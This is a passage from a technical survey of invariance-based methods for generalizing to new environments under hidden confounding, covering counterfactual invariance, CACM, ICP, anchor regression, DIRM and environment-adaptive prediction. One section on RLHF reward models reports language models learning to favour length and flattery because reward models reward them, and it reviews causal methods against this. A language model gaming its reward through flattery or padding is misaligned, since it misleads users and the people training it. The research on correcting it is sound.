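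The failure would be worse if electronics buyers preferred short reviews, because the correct ranking would reverse and the representation would still pass the marginal test. Veitch and colleagues give a guarantee for the case where the effects of Xₛ and U are additive and label frequencies don't change. The example meets the first condition, since detail adds 40 percentage points for both products, but not the second. The overall share of helpful reviews falls from 70% to 40%, so every predicted probability is off by 30 points.

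The invariances in the table are easy to confuse with the conditions on Z because they look alike. Veitch and colleagues warn against treating an environment as a spurious factor. If reviews come from several websites, a predictor may need to ignore sentiment, but there is no reason its output should be the same had a review appeared on a different site.

### Why ideal data augmentation works for every family

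Researchers can avoid choosing among the invariances by using data augmentation, in which they alter the training inputs, for example by rotating an image or changing its brightness, and keep the labels. Wang and Veitch call an alteration label-preserving if it has the same effect as changing Z. Rotating a photograph by 30 degrees has the same effect as holding the camera at another angle, and it doesn't change the number of damaged vessels.

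Suppose someone had alterations that covered every possible value of Z. Wang and Veitch prove that either of two training methods would then find the best counterfactually invariant predictor:

1. Minimize the loss on the original data while requiring φ(X) = φ(t(X)) for every alteration t.
2. Minimize the loss on the altered data, if the features that Z affects carry no further information about the label once Xₛ and Z are known.

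The first method works for all three families because its requirement is the definition of counterfactual invariance, which doesn't depend on whether Y causes X or where U acts. The second works because varying Z independently of the label removes the association between them. It needs the extra condition because some features may depend on Y and Z jointly. For example, an actor's name might suggest a good comedy but a bad drama, and a model could still use that combination.

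Complete sets of alterations are rare because people usually don't know everything that Z includes. A clinic can brighten and darken its retinal photographs, but this doesn't cover the effects of a worn camera or dilating eye drops. An alteration may also change the label, as when changing a bird's color makes the picture show a different species. Deep networks sometimes memorize the alterations used in training and fail on new ones.

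One could train a network to discover suitable alterations, but because Z is unrecorded, training it would require either detailed knowledge of the problem's structure or some statistical relation among the environment, the label and the features. Wang and Veitch note that learning alterations from such a relation amounts to enforcing a distributional invariance, so one must again choose which invariance to use. They still recommend partial augmentation, because label-preserving changes can reduce reliance on Z even if they don't eliminate it.

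### Deriving the constraints for several factors at once

Real datasets can have several spurious factors with different relations to the label. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study this case. They assume that hidden causal features X_c cause the label and that recorded attributes A, such as color or camera angle, affect the image without causing the label. They distinguish four ways in which an attribute can relate to the label:

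| Relation of A to Y | Example of a connection | Condition that X_c satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | X_c ⊥ A, also given Y |
| Causal | X_c → Y → A | X_c ⊥ A \| Y |
| Confounded | X_c → Y ← U → A | X_c ⊥ A |
| Selected | Y and A both affect inclusion in the data | X_c ⊥ A \| Y |

Here "causal" means that the label causes the attribute, as in the original Colored MNIST. The confounded case requires independence without conditioning on the label, while the causal and selected cases require conditioning on it. Therefore, no condition in the table is valid in every row.

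Kaur and colleagues look for a predictor with the lowest risk among those that have the same risk in every environment. They prove that for any algorithm that always imposes one fixed independence condition on its representation, there is a graph and a training dataset for which it can't produce that predictor, even with a single attribute. This helps explain why methods that do well on one benchmark often fail on another, although the theorem doesn't show that such failures are common.

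The Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM) algorithm has two stages. First, the user either specifies how each attribute relates to the label or supplies a causal graph, and CACM derives the independences that X_c must satisfy. For a general graph, it checks, for each attribute, whether some set of observed variables blocks all paths between that attribute and X_c. Second, it trains the network with an MMD penalty for each derived independence.

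Kaur and colleagues compared CACM with ERM and 14 other methods on three image collections. In small NORB, a collection of toy photographs, lighting was related to the type of toy, while the camera angle varied independently. In Waterbirds, the type of bird was related to the background, and a harder version added weather effects. The Waterbirds figures are accuracies on the worst-performing group:

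| Task | ERM | Best of 14 other methods | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, color | 30.9% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| MNIST, rotation | 61.9% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| MNIST, both | 25.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Small NORB, lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Small NORB, camera angle | 78.6% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Small NORB, both | 64.0% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds, background | 66.0% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Waterbirds, background and weather | 37.0% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

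CACM's advantage is large when the label influences the attribute and negligible when the two are independent. Part of this advantage comes from extra information, since CACM penalized dependence on recorded attributes like lighting, while the other methods' constraints concerned the environment as a whole. All the methods used validation data that followed the test distribution.

A comparison of different constraints within CACM isolates the effect of the graph. For lighting in small NORB, the results were:

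| Representation independent of lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each class | 79.7% |
| Within each class and environment | 85.4% |

Only the last constraint matches how the data were generated. The label determined the lighting, so the constraint must condition on the label. The environments also contained different toys, which links the causal features to the environment, so the constraint must condition on the environment too. On Colored MNIST, where the digits came from the same distribution in every environment, conditioning on the environment made little difference (70.4% with it and 69.7% without).

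Even the worst constraint in this table beat every competing method, none of which exceeded 66.7%. Recording the lighting seems to have raised accuracy by about 6 points, and choosing the right constraint by up to 13 more. The right constraint also made training less fragile, whereas with a wrong one, accuracy fell below 40% as the penalty's weight increased. In the task where both lighting and camera angle shifted, swapping their roles lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 65.1%.

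The results on Waterbirds give less support for matching the constraint to the graph. The label and the background are causally related, so methods that match distributions within classes should have an advantage. Of two such methods, C-MMD beat its marginal counterpart by 77.0% to 68.1%, but CDANN lost to its counterpart by 69.9% to 78.5%. Training details can evidently matter as much as the choice of invariance. Kaur and colleagues also limited their image experiments to independent and causal attributes, and tested the confounded and selected cases on simple synthetic data.

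### Reward models for language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied counterfactual invariance to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. If people more often preferred the longer answer, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model then learns to write longer answers.

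Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into bins by length and penalize differences between the bins' reward distributions. This is the marginal penalty of Veitch and colleagues. A second version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. Wang and colleagues report that their approach reduces several biases, including preferences for length and flattery.

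Their flattery experiment shows why the choice between the two versions matters. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the rejected one 20% of the time, so the label influenced whether the phrase appeared. Kaur and colleagues classify this relation as causal, which calls for the second version. Most answers with the phrase are correct, so a reward that depended only on correctness would be higher on average for them, and the marginal penalty would discourage such a reward.

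*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead trains a reward model, CausalRM, to separate the causal part of its representation from the rest. On mathematical reasoning problems, CausalRM's average reward was nearly the same for short and long answers, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length bins. The test covered only preferred answers. It also compared averages, so like the independence conditions above, it can't show that lengthening a particular answer would leave its reward unchanged.

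A direct test would need two versions of an answer that differ only in length, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into an otherwise identical one of length 50. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the related problem that rewriting an answer to improve one relevant quality can accidentally change irrelevant ones. Its remedy includes matching pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labeling each pair a tie. A model that had learned to reward bullet points would then learn not to reward them when the content is irrelevant.

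Counterfactual versions are easier to produce when the spurious factor is a few words in a prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. The reward model contributed by scoring the same response higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

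Demir and colleagues take pairs of prompts that differ in race or gender and compare the answers to both under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "she" and "he". They train the language model to reduce the gap in average reward, and report smaller differences between groups without a loss of overall quality. They also label each pair by whether race or gender matters to a correct answer, and require invariance only where it doesn't, since a question about cancer screening, for example, may need different answers for men and women. A developer can use the causal graph to work out how to enforce an invariance, but someone still has to decide which factors the model should ignore.

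### The hidden confounder that the definition excludes

The most important limit of Wang and Veitch's framework is the rule that U may not confound the stable features and the label. In the medical example, this means diet can affect the disease only through body mass. If diet also affects the disease through blood pressure, which nobody recorded, the graph contains both U → Xₛ → Y and U → Y, so it belongs to none of the families.

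None of the three invariances then holds in general, even for a representation that ignores Z. The distribution of body mass differs between regions because diet does. It also differs between regions among patients with the disease, since conditioning on Y doesn't block the path E → U → Xₛ. And patients with the same body mass have different risks in different regions because of the path E → U → Y. A penalty for violating any of the three invariances could therefore remove body mass from the representation, even though body mass is a cause of the disease.

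Kaur and colleagues impose a similar restriction by assuming that P(Y | X_c) never changes. Ideal augmentation doesn't solve the problem either, because the relation between body mass and disease would still shift with diet even after the model stopped depending on Z. Wang and Veitch leave open how often real changes between environments have the invariant structure their framework requires.

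## When a hidden confounder affects both the causes and the label

When a hidden confounder affects both the label and its causes, as diet did in the body-mass example, none of the three invariances holds in general. A linear example with one feature shows what a researcher can still learn.

Let X be the dose of a drug, Y how much a patient improves, and U how ill the patient was at the start, which nobody recorded. All three are deviations from an average, so they can be negative. Doctors give more of the drug to sicker patients:

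- X = U + n
- Y = X − 2U + e

Here n stands for everything else that affects the dose, and e for everything else that affects improvement. U, n and e are independent, with variances 1, 1 and q. One extra unit of the drug causes one extra unit of improvement, so the causal slope is 1.

A regression of Y on X finds a slope of 0. Patients on high doses improve no more than the others because they were sicker to begin with, and with these numbers the two effects cancel. If U has variance v, the slope is

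1 − 2v/(v+1)

At a second hospital, where severity varies more and v = 3, the slope is −0.5 and the drug appears to be harmful.

With these two hospitals as environments, ICP tests two subsets, {X} and the empty set. It rejects {X} because the regression slopes differ between the hospitals, and it rejects the empty set because the variance of Y is 2 + q at the first hospital and 4 + q at the second. IRM requires one rule that is best at both hospitals. Only a constant prediction meets this requirement, so IRM predicts the average improvement for everyone.

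### What ICP still guarantees

Peters and colleagues consider what happens when someone runs the original ICP even though a confounder violates its assumptions. One possibility is that every subset fails, as in the drug example. ICP then returns no causes, which avoids false positives but also misses the true causes.

The true causes may instead fail the test while some other subset passes. Peters and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, ICP then has a probability of at least 1 − α of reporting only direct or indirect causes of the label.

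For example, suppose the dose also depends on a guideline W, so that X = W + U + n, and the two hospitals differ only in how much W varies between patients. Substituting for X gives Y = W − U + n + e. The relation between W and Y is the same at both hospitals, so the regression on W passes. The regression on X alone fails, but the regression on both passes, so the intersection of the passing subsets is W. ICP therefore identifies the guideline as a direct cause of improvement, when it is an indirect cause that works only through the dose.

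Peters and colleagues also propose a weaker test for data with hidden variables, which checks whether some coefficient γ gives Y − γX the same distribution in every environment. Unlike in the original test, this remainder may be correlated with X. The environment can change X in any way, and the label can influence the features, but the environment must not affect the hidden variables or act directly on the label. At the true coefficients, the remainder consists only of hidden variables and noise, whose distribution is the same in every environment. The true set of causes therefore satisfies the condition, so ICP's coverage guarantee still holds.

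In the drug example,

Y − γX = (1 − γ)n − (1 + γ)U + e

Setting γ = 1 removes n from the remainder, while setting γ = −1 removes U. The value that passes therefore depends on what the environments change:

| What differs between two hospitals | Regression of Y on X | γ that passes the weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of n (1 and 3) | Slopes 0 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean of n (0 and 1) | Slope 0 at both, intercepts 0 and 1 | 1 |
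| Variance of U (1 and 3) | Slopes 0 and −0.5 | −1 |
| Mean of U (0 and 1) | Slope 0 at both, intercepts 0 and −1 | −1 |

The ordinary regression changes in every row. The weaker test finds the causal slope if the hospitals differ in their prescribing habits (a change in n). If they differ in how sick their patients are, the test finds a slope with the wrong sign, and nothing in the data contradicts it.

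The weaker test is also hard to carry out. Ordinary regression does not find the right γ, because the remainder is correlated with X. Peters and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Environments as instruments

Economists call an environment an instrumental variable if it changes X, is independent of the hidden confounder U, and affects the label only through X.

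Suppose the second hospital's patients are equally sick, but each gets one more unit of the drug. Average dose and average improvement are then both higher by 1. Dividing the change in average Y by the change in average X gives 1, the causal slope. Severity cancels out because its average is the same at both hospitals.

Now suppose both hospitals prescribe in the same way, but patients at the second are one unit sicker. The average dose is again higher by 1, but average improvement changes by 1 − 2 = −1, so the same ratio is now −1.

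Telling these cases apart requires outside knowledge, such as knowing that a lottery assigned patients to hospitals. Adding more hospitals may not help. If the hospitals all differ in severity but not in prescribing, every pair gives a ratio of −1, and this agreement can be mistaken for confirmation.

With several features, the usual method is two-stage least squares, which predicts the features from the instrument and then regresses the label on those predictions. Peters and colleagues list three limitations. The label must not affect any of the features, the instrument must change the features' averages, and a single yes-or-no instrument can handle only one feature.

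Their weaker invariance test has none of these limitations. Suppose one environment adds independent noise to the features, and the noise varies in every direction of the feature space. Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the test then identifies all the causal coefficients, even though the two environments have the same averages. The first row of the table shows this result for one feature.

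The invariance test also handles weak instruments better than two-stage least squares does. When the environment barely affects X, two-stage least squares can amplify biases, whereas the invariance test gives wide confidence intervals and selects few features.

### Why the causal slope may not predict best

The causal slope answers the question of what would happen if a doctor changed a patient's dose. Predicting how much a patient on a given dose will improve is a different task, because the dose is also evidence of how sick the patient was. (A recorded proxy for severity would provide more such evidence.)

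Suppose a new hospital's prescribing is more erratic, which adds variance s to n. Predicting improvement as bX then gives an average squared error of

(1 − b)²(1 + s) + (1 + b)² + q

| Slope b | s = 0 | s = 2 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + q | 4 + q | 10 + q |
| 0.5 | 2.5 + q | 3 + q | 4.5 + q |
| 1 | 4 + q | 4 + q | 4 + q |

The causal slope has the same error at every s, but at s = 0 it has the largest error of any slope in the table. At s = 2, its error equals that of a slope of 0, and a slope of 0.5 has a smaller error than both. The best slope for a given s is s/(s + 2), which approaches 1 only as s grows without limit.

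If the new hospital differs in severity, the causal slope can be much worse. With v = 3 and no change in prescribing, its error is 12 + q, compared with 4 + q for a slope of 0 and 3 + q for a slope of −0.5.

These numbers illustrate the case for bounded robustness. Its supporters accept that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error if interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large, but they argue that real changes have limits and that a predictor should minimize the worst-case error within those limits.

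### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed a method for doing this without knowing the underlying equations. It needs an anchor A, a recorded variable that influences the system but that nothing in the system influences, such as the hospital, the year or the experimental batch. The method splits the prediction error Y − bX into the part that a linear function of A can explain and the rest, and then chooses b to minimize

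E[(rest)²] + γ × E[(part explained by A)²]

If the anchor is the hospital, the explained part is the average error at each hospital, and the rest is how far each patient's error is from that average. The parameter γ (unrelated to the coefficient in the ICP test) sets how heavily differences between hospitals count:

- At γ = 0 they don't count at all, which amounts to adjusting for the hospital.
- At γ = 1 the method is ordinary least squares.
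- As γ goes to infinity, it approaches two-stage least squares with the hospital as the instrument.

After centering the data, one multiplies each hospital's average X and average Y by √γ, leaves the deviations from those averages unchanged, and runs ordinary least squares.

Suppose two equally large hospitals prescribe 1 unit more and 1 unit less than average, and their patients are equally sick. The average error is then 1 − b at one hospital and −(1 − b) at the other, so the objective is

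(1 − b)²(1 + γ) + (1 + b)² + q

This is the earlier formula for the error at a new hospital, with γ in place of s. Setting γ = 2 therefore gives a slope of 0.5, which is best for a hospital that adds variance 2 to the dose, even though neither training hospital did so.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this correspondence is general. In a linear model, the objective equals the largest expected squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts are in the directions the anchor moved the variables during training, and γ limits their size. In the drug example, γ = 2 covers changes in the average dose of up to √2 (about 1.41) units, compared with 1 unit in the training data.

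In one of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' examples, a hidden variable raises both X and Y. The causal slope is 1, least squares gives 1.67, and adjusting for the anchor gives 2. If X then shifts by 1.8, their equations imply squared errors of 5.0, 4.7 and 6.2 for these three slopes. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives a slope of about 1.29 and an error of 4.3.

The user still has to choose γ. If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, γ can be interpreted without a causal model. The expected squared error varies with the value of the anchor, and the solution for each γ minimizes a particular percentile of those errors. For the 95th percentile, γ is about 3.84.

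Anchor regression assumes less than the instrumental-variable method because the anchor may also act on the label or the hidden confounder. But the anchor's effects must be linear shifts, and the coefficients linking the other variables and the distribution of their noise must stay the same.

The price of this flexibility is that the result may not be a causal effect. Suppose the two hospitals differ in average severity by one unit in each direction and prescribe in the same way. The objective becomes

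(1 − b)² + (1 + b)²(1 + γ) + q

The best slope is −γ/(γ + 2), which approaches −1 as γ grows. A doctor who read this slope as the drug's effect would conclude that the drug harms patients. The slope is correct as a prediction rule for hospitals with even sicker or healthier patients.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues run a similar simulation in which the hidden confounder shifts. At every size of shift they plot, predicting with the true causal effect works worse than least squares, adjustment for the anchor, and anchor regression with γ = 5. Knowing the causal effect therefore does not protect predictions against a change in the confounder.

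Comparing the coefficients at γ = 0 with those in the limit of large γ also provides a check for confounding. If they are the same, every value of γ in between gives those coefficients too. Under some conditions, including an acyclic graph in which an anchor affects every feature and no effects cancel by coincidence, this agreement means that no hidden variable confounds the features and the label, so the coefficients are causal effects. In the drug example with different prescribing habits, the coefficients at the two extremes are 0 and 1. This disagreement is a warning, but either a confounder or an anchor that affects the label directly could cause it.

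With a hospital label as the anchor, the penalty depends only on differences in averages. The two hospitals at the start of this section had the same average dose and improvement and differed only in the variance of U. The average error is therefore zero at both hospitals for any slope, so changing γ from one positive value to another does not change the result.

### Matching gradients across environments

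Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, propose an invariance that can also use differences in variance. They start from the gradient of the squared error, which for a single slope b is −2 × E[X(Y − bX)] and is zero at the best-fitting slope. The IRM penalty pushes a gradient of this kind toward zero in every environment.

With a hidden confounder, the gradient at the causal slope is not zero. In the drug example, Y − X is −2U + e, which is correlated with X because both contain U. The average product of Y − X and X is −2. This average doesn't depend on how much n varies, so it is the same at all hospitals that differ only in prescribing. Bellot and van der Schaar therefore look for coefficients at which the gradients are equal, whatever their value.

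If n has variance w, then

E[X(Y − bX)] = (1 − b)w − (1 + b)

The right side is the same for two different values of w only when b = 1. IRM would require it to be zero for both values, which no slope can achieve.

Bellot and van der Schaar prove that the causal parameters have equal gradients in all environments if the model is additive and invertible and the environments change only the noise in the features. If only one set of parameters has this property, matching gradients across environments will find the causal set. With too few differences between environments, many sets may have this property.

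The assumption about what changes between environments is again essential. If the hospitals differ in the variance v of U instead, the average product is (1 − b) − (1 + b)v, which is the same across hospitals only when b = −1.

Their method, Derivative Invariant Risk Minimization (DIRM), learns a representation and a final layer with weights β. It minimizes

average loss + λ × variance across environments of the gradient with respect to β

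At λ = 0 this is ERM, and a large λ forces the gradients to be equal. In the drug example, if n has variance 1 in one hospital and 3 in the other, the slope is (1 + 4λ)/(3 + 4λ). As λ grows, the slope moves from 1/3, the least-squares slope for the pooled data, toward the causal slope of 1. DIRM therefore gives a range of solutions between least squares and the causal one, as anchor regression does.

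Bellot and van der Schaar connect this objective to robustness by considering combinations of the training environments with weights that can be negative. Giving the second hospital a weight of 1.5 and the first a weight of −0.5 produces the error of a hospital where n has variance 4, which is higher than in any of the training data. They bound the worst error over such combinations by the sum of the average training loss, a multiple of the largest difference in gradients, and a multiple of the largest difference in the average squared label. Training can't reduce the last term. The bound also depends on gradients at all permitted values of β, while the algorithm checks only the current value, and Bellot and van der Schaar acknowledge that this weakens the connection between the objective and robustness.

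In the first simulation, the true coefficients on two features were 0 and 1. ERM estimated 0.91 and −1.02, IRM 0.75 and −0.76, and gradient matching 0.01 and 0.95. This result needs checking. In the equations as printed, the confounder cancels out and the label is always zero, so the reported estimates must come from a somewhat different model.

A second simulation more closely matches the bounded-robustness argument. Bellot and van der Schaar shifted the noise in a feature, the hidden confounder, or the noise in the label between training environments, then made the same shift larger in the test data. Gradient matching's error stayed stable in all three cases, while the causal solution's error was stable only when the feature noise shifted.

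They also tested DIRM on three medical tasks with roughly balanced labels, where guessing would score about 50%. REx, one of the methods they compared it with, penalizes differences in loss between environments instead of differences in gradients. The test accuracies were:

| Method | Pneumonia from X-rays | Parkinson's disease from speech | Survival after heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.7% | 62.8% | 75.4% |
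| IRM | 58.6% | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| REx | 57.7% | 72.5% | 75.1% |
| DIRM | 63.1% | 72.4% | 77.6% |

The largest lead over IRM and REx is on the X-rays, but that task provides little evidence about confounding of the label's true causes. In the two training environments, 90% and 80% of the pneumonia cases came from NIH and the rest from a medical center in Guangzhou. In the test data, only 10% came from NIH. The main difficulty was therefore a spurious link between a hospital's image style and the diagnosis.

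The heart-failure task is a better match. Bellot and van der Schaar removed the patients' ages, which were associated with survival, blood pressure and body mass index. They trained on four medical studies and tested on the fifth, holding out each of the five in turn. DIRM beat the next-best method by 2 percentage points, with reported standard deviations of roughly 1 point, but there were only five test studies.

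On three standard image collections, DIRM's accuracy was within 1 point of ERM's. The method is sensitive to the training schedule. On the X-rays, its accuracy was 54.1% when the penalty increased after 2 passes through the data, 63.8% after 6 and 58.2% after 12. Bellot and van der Schaar describe this as a potentially significant limitation, because users must choose the schedule in advance.

### When a new environment shifts in an unseen direction

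Anchor regression and DIRM protect against larger versions of shifts that already appear in the training data. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies how much robustness is achievable when a new environment also shifts the features in a direction that no training environment did.

In this linear model, each environment adds a shift to the features that is independent of the hidden confounders. The causal coefficients and the noise distribution stay the same across environments. The hidden confounders can affect both the features and the label, but environments cannot act on the confounders or directly on the label. These assumptions are stricter than those of anchor regression, which allows environments to do both.

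Under these assumptions, the training data determine the causal coefficients only along the directions in which the environments differed. Suppose the hospitals in the drug example also record hours of physiotherapy, X₂, and all assign it the same way. A regression gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.5. Physiotherapy might help by that amount, it might do nothing and go mostly to patients who would have improved anyway, or it might even be harmful. All of these explanations fit the training data equally well.

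If a new hospital assigns physiotherapy differently, a predictor's error depends on which explanation is true. The usual robust risk, the largest error over the permitted shifts, is therefore unknown even with unlimited training data. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang instead minimize the worst-case robust risk, which is the predictor's largest robust risk across all models that fit the training data. Jalaldoust and colleagues use similar reasoning for partial transportability, but derive the possible models from a causal diagram.

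The worst case could be infinite without some limit on the causal coefficients, so Kostin, Gnecco and Yang assume a maximum length C for the vector of coefficients. In the example, suppose this limit means that the true effect of X₂ is somewhere between −1 and 1. Let X₂ have variance 1 in training and be uncorrelated with the dose, and let the new hospital add variance t to it. A predictor that gives X₂ a positive weight b₂ then has two extra sources of error:

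t × (1 + b₂)² + (0.5 − b₂)²

The first term is the damage if the true effect is −1, the worst possibility for a positive weight. The second is the accuracy lost by not using the regression coefficient of 0.5. With t = 0.1, the best weight is about 0.36. Once t reaches 0.5, the best weight is 0, so the predictor should not use physiotherapy.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang prove the general version of this result. If the shifts in new directions are large enough, the best linear predictor gives those directions no weight. As the shifts get smaller, it uses more of the information in those directions. Some of the added error is unavoidable. Even with b₂ = 0, the worst-case error in the example grows by t, because the true effect of physiotherapy might be 1 or −1.

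Anchor regression and ordinary least squares would both keep the weight of 0.5 on X₂, since no training environment gives a reason to reduce it. Their worst-case error grows by 2.25t, more than twice as fast. Anchor regression stays close to optimal if the new shift is very small. If all the shifts are in new directions, its worst-case error grows as fast as that of least squares, and it loses its advantage.

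Kostin, Gnecco and Yang tested the idea on gene-expression data. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. Each training set combined undisturbed samples with samples in which experimenters had knocked out one of those three genes. The four test sets included different proportions of samples in which one of the other two genes had been knocked out.

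When the test data contained only the knockout seen in training, anchor regression and a related method that also uses variance shifts performed best. Once the test data included other knockouts, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The worst-case robust predictor did better than least squares, by a margin that grew with the share of unseen knockouts. Its error rose relatively little as the disturbances became stronger.

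These results are averages over 28 genes and three training sets per gene, so they don't show how often the ranking held for an individual gene. Knockouts also suit the theory unusually well, because the experimenters knew which gene they had disturbed and never knocked out the gene whose activity they were predicting. A hospital can rarely be as sure that a new environment changes only the features.

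The worst-case predictor also needs a limit on the causal coefficients and a guess about the size and direction of future shifts. If the guess is too cautious, the predictor discards useful features. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues note more generally that bounded and partially identified robustness both still optimize for the worst environment in some set, which can reduce accuracy in a particular environment when data from it are available.

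## The case for predictors that adapt to each environment

Bounded robustness prepares a single predictor for the worst environment in some set. Another strategy is to find out what the new environment is like and adjust the predictor to it. If environments differ only in the distribution of a hidden confounder U, then P(X,Y|U), the joint distribution of features and label at each value of U, is the same everywhere. The best prediction in environment e averages fixed relations with changing weights:

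P_e(Y | X) = Σ_u P(Y | X, U=u) × P_e(U=u | X)

The best predictor for an environment combines the relations between features and label that hold for different values of the hidden confounder U, with weights that depend on how common each value is. Those weights change between environments, so a fixed predictor can't be best in all of them. A predictor that keeps these relations separate only needs new weights in a new environment.

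Suppose a hospital predicts readmission from whether a patient has high blood pressure, and U is whether the patient has a low income. High blood pressure affects 80% of low-income patients and 20% of the others. With high blood pressure, 70% of low-income patients and 30% of the others return. Without it, 50% and 10% do. Low-income patients make up 20% of the first hospital and 80% of the second, and nothing else differs:

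| Patients | Readmitted at the first hospital | Readmitted at the second |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 50% | 68% |
| Normal blood pressure | 12% | 30% |

Neither P(Y|X) nor P(X|Y) is stable here. The share of patients with high blood pressure rises from 32% to 68%. The label-shift correction of Lipton and colleagues, which assumes that P(X|Y) is fixed, would give an estimated readmission rate of 105% from that rise, while the true rate is 56%.

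### Why pooling can give the wrong sign

In *When Shift Happens* (2026), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues argue that hidden confounding explains why ERM often matches or beats methods designed for new environments. They claim to prove that generalizing under shifts in hidden confounding requires learning relations specific to each environment. They also argue that features that are neither causes nor effects of the label can help, because these features may be proxies for U.

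Their synthetic data use the label equation from the drug example, Y = X − 2U + noise, with X = 0.3U + noise. U averages −2 and 2 in the two training environments, and 0 and 4 in the test environments. If all the noise terms, and U within each environment, have variance 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.45 within every environment, but a regression on the pooled training data gives a slope of −1.07. The pooled line slopes downward because the training environment with the higher average U has a higher average X and a much lower average Y.

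Adding proxies to the pooled regression brings the slope closer to the right one. With 20 proxies, each equal to 0.1U plus noise of variance 1, the slope on X is −0.22. The average squared errors under these assumptions are:

| Predictor | U averages 0 | U averages 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal slope of 1 | 5.0 | 69.0 |
| Pooled regression on X | 7.2 | 37.6 |
| Pooled regression on X and 20 proxies | 6.5 | 17.2 |
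| Line fitted in the new environment | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Using proxies cuts the pooled regression's error in the distant environment by more than half, but a line fitted in that environment has far lower error. Fitting that line requires labels from the environment, or at least an estimate of its average U.

### The decomposition of predictive information

The general argument uses mutual information. I(A;B) measures, in bits, how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A, and I(A;B|C) is the same quantity when C is already known. A prediction Ŷ computed from the representation φ(X) can't contain more information about the label than φ does, so

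I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ)

The last term, the residual, is information in φ that the prediction fails to use. There are two ways to bring in the environment E:

I(φ;Y) = I(φ;Y|E) + I(φ;E) − I(φ;E|Y)

I(φ;Y) = I(φ;Y|E) + I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|φ)

Reddy and colleagues average the two. They call I(φ;Y|E) conditional informativeness, which is how much information the representation contains about the label within an environment. The other four terms, in the order above, are feature shift, variation, label shift and concept shift. This decomposition holds for any causal graph.

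The next step is the doubtful one. If U affects both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X, Reddy and colleagues claim that the four shift terms cancel. What remains is

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ)

If this were true, a predictor that made the best use of the features within each environment would also contain the most information about the label overall.

When X causes Y, the label is a collider between X and U, so conditioning on it opens a path from φ to E. From this they infer that variation is at least as large as feature shift. They also infer that label shift is at least as large as concept shift, because conditioning on φ partly blocks the path from the environment to the label.

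But the two expansions of I(φ;Y) imply that feature shift minus variation always equals label shift minus concept shift. One inequality requires this difference to be at most zero and the other requires it to be at least zero, so it must be exactly zero. When Y causes X, both inequalities flip, and the difference must still be zero.

There is no reason for the difference to be zero in general. Suppose two environments each supply half the data, U is 0 throughout one and 1 throughout the other, and X and Y are independent copies of U that are each right 90% of the time. Let φ be X itself:

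| Term | Bits |
|---|---|
| Conditional informativeness, I(X;Y given E) | 0 |
| Feature shift, I(X;E) | 0.53 |
| Variation, I(X;E given Y) | 0.21 |
| Label shift, I(Y;E) | 0.53 |
| Concept shift, I(Y;E given X) | 0.21 |
| Total information, I(X;Y) | 0.32 |

Both differences are 0.32 bits. The two-term formula implies that X contains no information about the label, although X and Y agree in 82% of cases. A very weak arrow between X and Y, in either direction, would barely change these numbers. The mistake is to infer amounts of information from the graph, because an open path allows two variables to be dependent but doesn't determine how strongly. Conditioning on the label also reveals most of the information in U, which removes much of the information that X had about the environment.

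The slides for the authors' 2026 conference talk repeat the pairs of inequalities and present the formula as a theorem. The slides for *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a follow-up by the same group, use the formula as background.

Several conclusions don't need the formula. The mixture equation at the start of this section shows that the best predictor can depend on the distribution of U. Conditional informativeness is also the right quantity to maximize for a predictor that knows both the environment and φ, because its total information is I(Y;E) + I(φ;Y|E), and the choice of φ can't affect the first term. These conclusions don't establish that generalization *requires* environment-specific relations. If an environment offers no information about its own U, a predictor can't adapt to it, and a robust fixed predictor may be the best choice.

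A feature that adds information about the label within environments always raises conditional informativeness. But it can also raise concept shift, contrary to Reddy and colleagues' claim that such a feature always lowers it. Suppose U has two yes-or-no parts, the environment fixes one, a proxy records the other, and the label is 1 when they differ. Without the proxy, the label is 50/50 in both environments. With it, the label is perfectly predictable within each environment, but the relation between proxy and label reverses from one environment to the other, so concept shift rises from zero to one bit.

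### When the confounder is on record during training

The simplest methods assume that someone recorded the confounder in the training data, even if it will be missing later. Landeiro and Culotta proposed one for text in 2016, which *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) later extended. It uses Pearl's back-door adjustment, which learns the label's probability for each combination of features and confounder and then averages over the confounder's overall frequencies:

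Σ_u P(Y | X, U=u) × P(U=u)

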